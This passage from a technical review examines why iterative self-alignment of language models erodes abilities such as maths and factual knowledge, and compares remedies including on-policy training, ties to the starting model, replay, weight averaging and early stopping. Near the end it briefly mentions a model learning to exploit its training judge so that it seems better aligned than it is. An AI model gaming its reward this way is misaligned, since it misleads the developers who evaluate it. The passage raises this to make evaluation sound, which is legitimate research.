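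The stronger version is to retrain M3 briefly, for a few dozen or a few hundred steps, on a small set of examples that aren't in the test, and measure its score along the way. M1 has to get the same retraining, because the examples may teach something new. Suppose M1 scored 70% and M3 scored 60%. If M3 climbs to 69% while M1 stays at 70%, self-alignment had mostly suppressed the ability. If M3 reaches 68% and M1 reaches 78%, the examples helped both models equally and the 10-point gap remains.

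Luo and colleagues did this in both settings. They retrained the bilingual model on mixed text, and it recovered French at once from early checkpoints, but much less readily after its representations had begun to decay. With the artificial language, they compared the model's relearning time with the learning time of a network that started from random weights. Between suppression and erasure, the model relearned rules at the upper three levels faster than the new network learned them. After erasure, it was faster only at the top level.

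Slow recovery is weaker evidence than fast recovery, though. Relearning slowed while the representations were still intact, because further fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less likely. At the lowest level, the fine-tuned model was always slower than the new network because it first had to undo the suppression. These relearning times come from a single seed.

In 2026, researchers found a similar result in much larger models when they trained Qwen and other open models on everyday chat answers written by Llama 8B. MMLU and IFEval scores mostly held up, but some of the models did much worse on competition maths, which takes long written reasoning. A little more training on chat answers that the model had written before this training usually restored most of the lost score. Those answers had little to do with the maths tests, and so few of them could hardly have taught competition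 maths. The researchers tentatively concluded that the models had picked up an unfamiliar style of reasoning that they used badly. Answers from much stronger models than Llama 8B could also lower scores, so the cause wasn't simply imitation of a weaker teacher.

### Training on the model's own samples

Those experiments suggest that another model's text can do damage even when its content is harmless. *Retaining by Doing* offers more systematic evidence. As described earlier, Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting after supervised training on a larger model's answers, and little or none when two Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each round. They also tried GRPO, which generates new answers at every step. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

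| Trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

On MMLU and Countdown, GRPO produced larger gains and no measurable forgetting. The drop is an average over tests that include two on safety, so part of it reflects changed responses to harmful requests rather than lost knowledge.

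Chen and colleagues also tested two other differences between GRPO and supervised training. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to the balance between learning and forgetting, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare each answer with others to the same prompt, usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot almost as little. GRPO's low forgetting therefore most likely comes from training on the model's own fresh samples.

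A toy model illustrates a possible reason why reinforcement learning preserves more existing knowledge than supervised training. It represents the probabilities of the model's answers as two humps, one for existing knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training penalises the model for giving any of the dataset's answers a low probability, so the model takes probability from the old hump to cover them all. Reinforcement learning adjusts only answers that the model already gives, so it can move the new hump into place without disturbing the old one. In the simulation, supervised training lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old hump, on a scale from 0 to 1, while reinforcement learning kept nearly all of it. When the model started with only one hump, reinforcement learning lost more than supervised training (0.70 against 0.64). The explanation therefore depends on the model already having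 a separate hump for the new task.

This mostly favors self-alignment. In self-rewarding, the current model writes both the preferred and rejected answers. Self-play takes its preferred answers from a fixed dataset, so it should cause more forgetting for the same gain, but the published runs differ in too many other ways to check this. Samples also become outdated during a round, because the model keeps changing while its training answers don't. Several short rounds should therefore be safer than one long round with the same total data.

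Fresh samples don't protect against wrong labels. The plain self-rewarding loop in the CREAM experiments used fresh samples without a checker and lost 19 points on GSM8K.

### What the theory of self-rewarding proves

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses a loop whose reward is the model's own log-probability. Fu and colleagues prove a result about the model's confidence, not its correctness, so the paper doesn't settle whether repeated rounds are safe. Their central quantity is $\kappa_0$, the average of $1/p$ over prompts, where $p$ is the probability the seed model gives its most likely answer. It is about 1.7 if $p$ is 60% for every prompt, and about 1,000 if the model always spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 answers.

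For a single round with $n$ pairs of answers, they prove that in the hardest cases the failure rate is at least of the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$. After $T$ rounds, the chance that the model gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right)\quad\text{with}\quad q=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}},$$

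leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any favourite answer has, over all prompts and all rounds, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite and its runner-up. Fu and colleagues assume that both stay above zero throughout, that the best possible model is among those the training can reach, and that $\beta$ is at most of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

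The second term in the brackets is the influence of the seed model, and it shrinks exponentially. But even when $T=1$ it is no larger than the first term, because $c$ is a minimum that includes the seed model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. Going from one round to infinitely many can therefore at most halve the bound. Much of the guarantee that seems to come from iteration comes from the assumption that confidence is stable in every round.

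The condition on $\beta$ also allows only a weak penalty for departing from the previous model. With $n=100$ and $\beta=0.1$, the closed form raises every probability to the eleventh power and renormalizes, so 60% and 40% become 98.9% and 1.1% in one round. The guarantee averages over the training prompts, so it doesn't rule out the model forgetting abilities that those prompts don't exercise.

### Tying the model to its starting point

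If drift is the cause, the obvious remedy is to pull the model back. Ordinary self-play and SPPO tie each model only to its predecessor. Tang and colleagues add a second tie, to the model that entered the loop:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RSPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}}+\lambda\,R(\pi_\theta,\pi_{M1})$$

$R$ measures the distance from M1, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. They tried several distances. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{M1})$, is high when the new model favours answers that M1 finds unlikely. Forward KL swaps the two models, and is high when the new model abandons answers that M1 would give. For Mistral 7B, a mixture of the two worked best. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length:

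| Model | SPPO | RSPO |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | 24.8 | 23.2 |
| M3 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| M4 | 28.5 | 35.4 |

The extra tie hurt results slightly in the first round but helped a lot by the third. Answers to the same prompt also became more varied. The final win rate rose from 38.8 to 43.7 with Llama 3 8B and from 50.5 to 51.8 with Gemma 2B, though the Gemma gain could be chance. Tang and colleagues compared the distances and weights on AlpacaEval itself, so the best settings may look somewhat better than they are.

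The main results for RSPO cover chat tests, reward-model scores and variety, but not factual knowledge or maths, so its effect on capability is unknown. Other evidence doesn't settle the question. KL penalties made little difference in *Retaining by Doing* and didn't help in Lin's runs, and in the T-SPIN experiments a version without a reference model kept its MMLU score.

One can also pull on the parameters instead of the probabilities. At every step, Luo and colleagues moved each parameter $\theta$ a small part of the way back to its pretrained value $\theta_0$:

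$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\lambda(\theta_0-\theta)$$

The model stopped writing the deleted rules just as quickly as before, but a strong enough pull preserved their representations for the whole run. Weight decay, a common training setting, instead pulls parameters towards zero, and when strong, it made the representations disappear sooner. Developers can check that setting with almost no effort. No one has tested whether either effect carries over from a 12.6-million-parameter model to a preference loop.

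### Replay and weight averaging

Replay mixes earlier data into each new round, so that training also discourages changes that would harm old abilities. The best evidence of its effect on both old abilities and new gains still comes from InstructGPT, where mixing in pretraining text recovered much of the loss on public datasets and kept most of the gain in human preference. DICE replays older preference data, but it was tested only on chat quality.

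For self-alignment, M1's own answers to a wide range of prompts would make convenient replay data. They need no human writers, and they are the type of text that restored maths scores after off-model training. They would also preserve M1's mistakes, so wrong answers need to be filtered out where answers can be checked. Replay takes up part of every batch, which slows the intended training. The replay data must also leave out questions that resemble the tests, or a recovered score will only show that the model has practised for the tests.

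Weight averaging needs no further training. It blends the parameters of two checkpoints,

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{M1}+\alpha\,\theta_{M3},$$

so that $\alpha=0.5$ gives a model halfway between them. The hope is that most of the alignment gain survives while much of the damage disappears. Harmon and colleagues list averaging of checkpoints from before and after preference training among the known remedies for forgetting, but their own tests of averaging, on other kinds of training, didn't reliably reduce it. A model halfway between two others in its parameters need not be halfway between them in behaviour. Since trying five values of $\alpha$ costs only five evaluations, averaging is still worth an attempt before retraining anything.

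### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to keep an earlier model. Lin automated this with a rule that carries forward the highest-scoring checkpoint from each campaign and limits the next campaign to about three more steps than that checkpoint took to reach. The 7-billion-parameter model's final pass@1 was 22.2% over three seeds with the rule and 11.8% over five seeds without it. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and 22.2% is below the untrained model's 25.0%. With GRPO, the rule did better than ordinary training on two seeds but ended at 0% on the third.

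The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to chance. In a shorter experiment on Python problems, Lin always continued from the best-scoring checkpoint and ended at 0.4%, whereas continuing from the last one gave 24.2%. Each score needs to come from enough questions that the highest one reflects a real difference between checkpoints.

The stopping rule also has to be based on the right measure. In the 2026 rerun of self-play, stopping at M4 would have kept MMLU at 57.7% instead of 53.6%, with a slightly higher mean over the ten tests. That choice is easy in hindsight, but to decide in advance, a developer could set a tolerated loss for each protected ability and stop when the upper confidence limit on the loss, $L$, exceeds it. Win rates alone are not enough, because in the original self-rewarding run they were still rising as most benchmark scores fell.

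### Comparing remedies at the same gain

A remedy, like a control run, can appear to reduce capability loss only because the model learned less. A fair test therefore compares self-alignment with and without the remedy at the same alignment gain.

In the RSPO results, for example, RSPO's M3 has a corrected win rate of 27.9% and SPPO's M4 has 28.5%, so the two are about equally well aligned by this measure. Running MMLU, GSM8K and the rest of the suite on both would show whether RSPO reaches that level with less loss of capability. Comparing the two M4 models would not show this, because their win rates are seven points apart. When no two checkpoints have similar win rates, the developer can save several from each run, plot the capability score against the win rate and compare the curves.

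The developer should also tune the plain loop. If they try eight values of $\lambda$ for the remedy, they should try eight combinations of learning rate and stopping point for the loop without it. The remedy should outperform a lower learning rate in particular, since lowering the learning rate takes no extra work to implement. The developer should measure the alignment gain with a different judge from the one used in training. Otherwise, a model that has learned to exploit the training judge will seem better aligned than it is.

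The next step is to run both versions on the same suite, with the same prompts and scoring, using questions that weren't used to choose the settings. For instance, one could tune on 600 GSM8K problems and test on the other 719. If 20% of answers flip, 719 problems are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 4 points, so a remedy that saves one or two points would need a larger test. Each version also needs at least three full training runs from M1.
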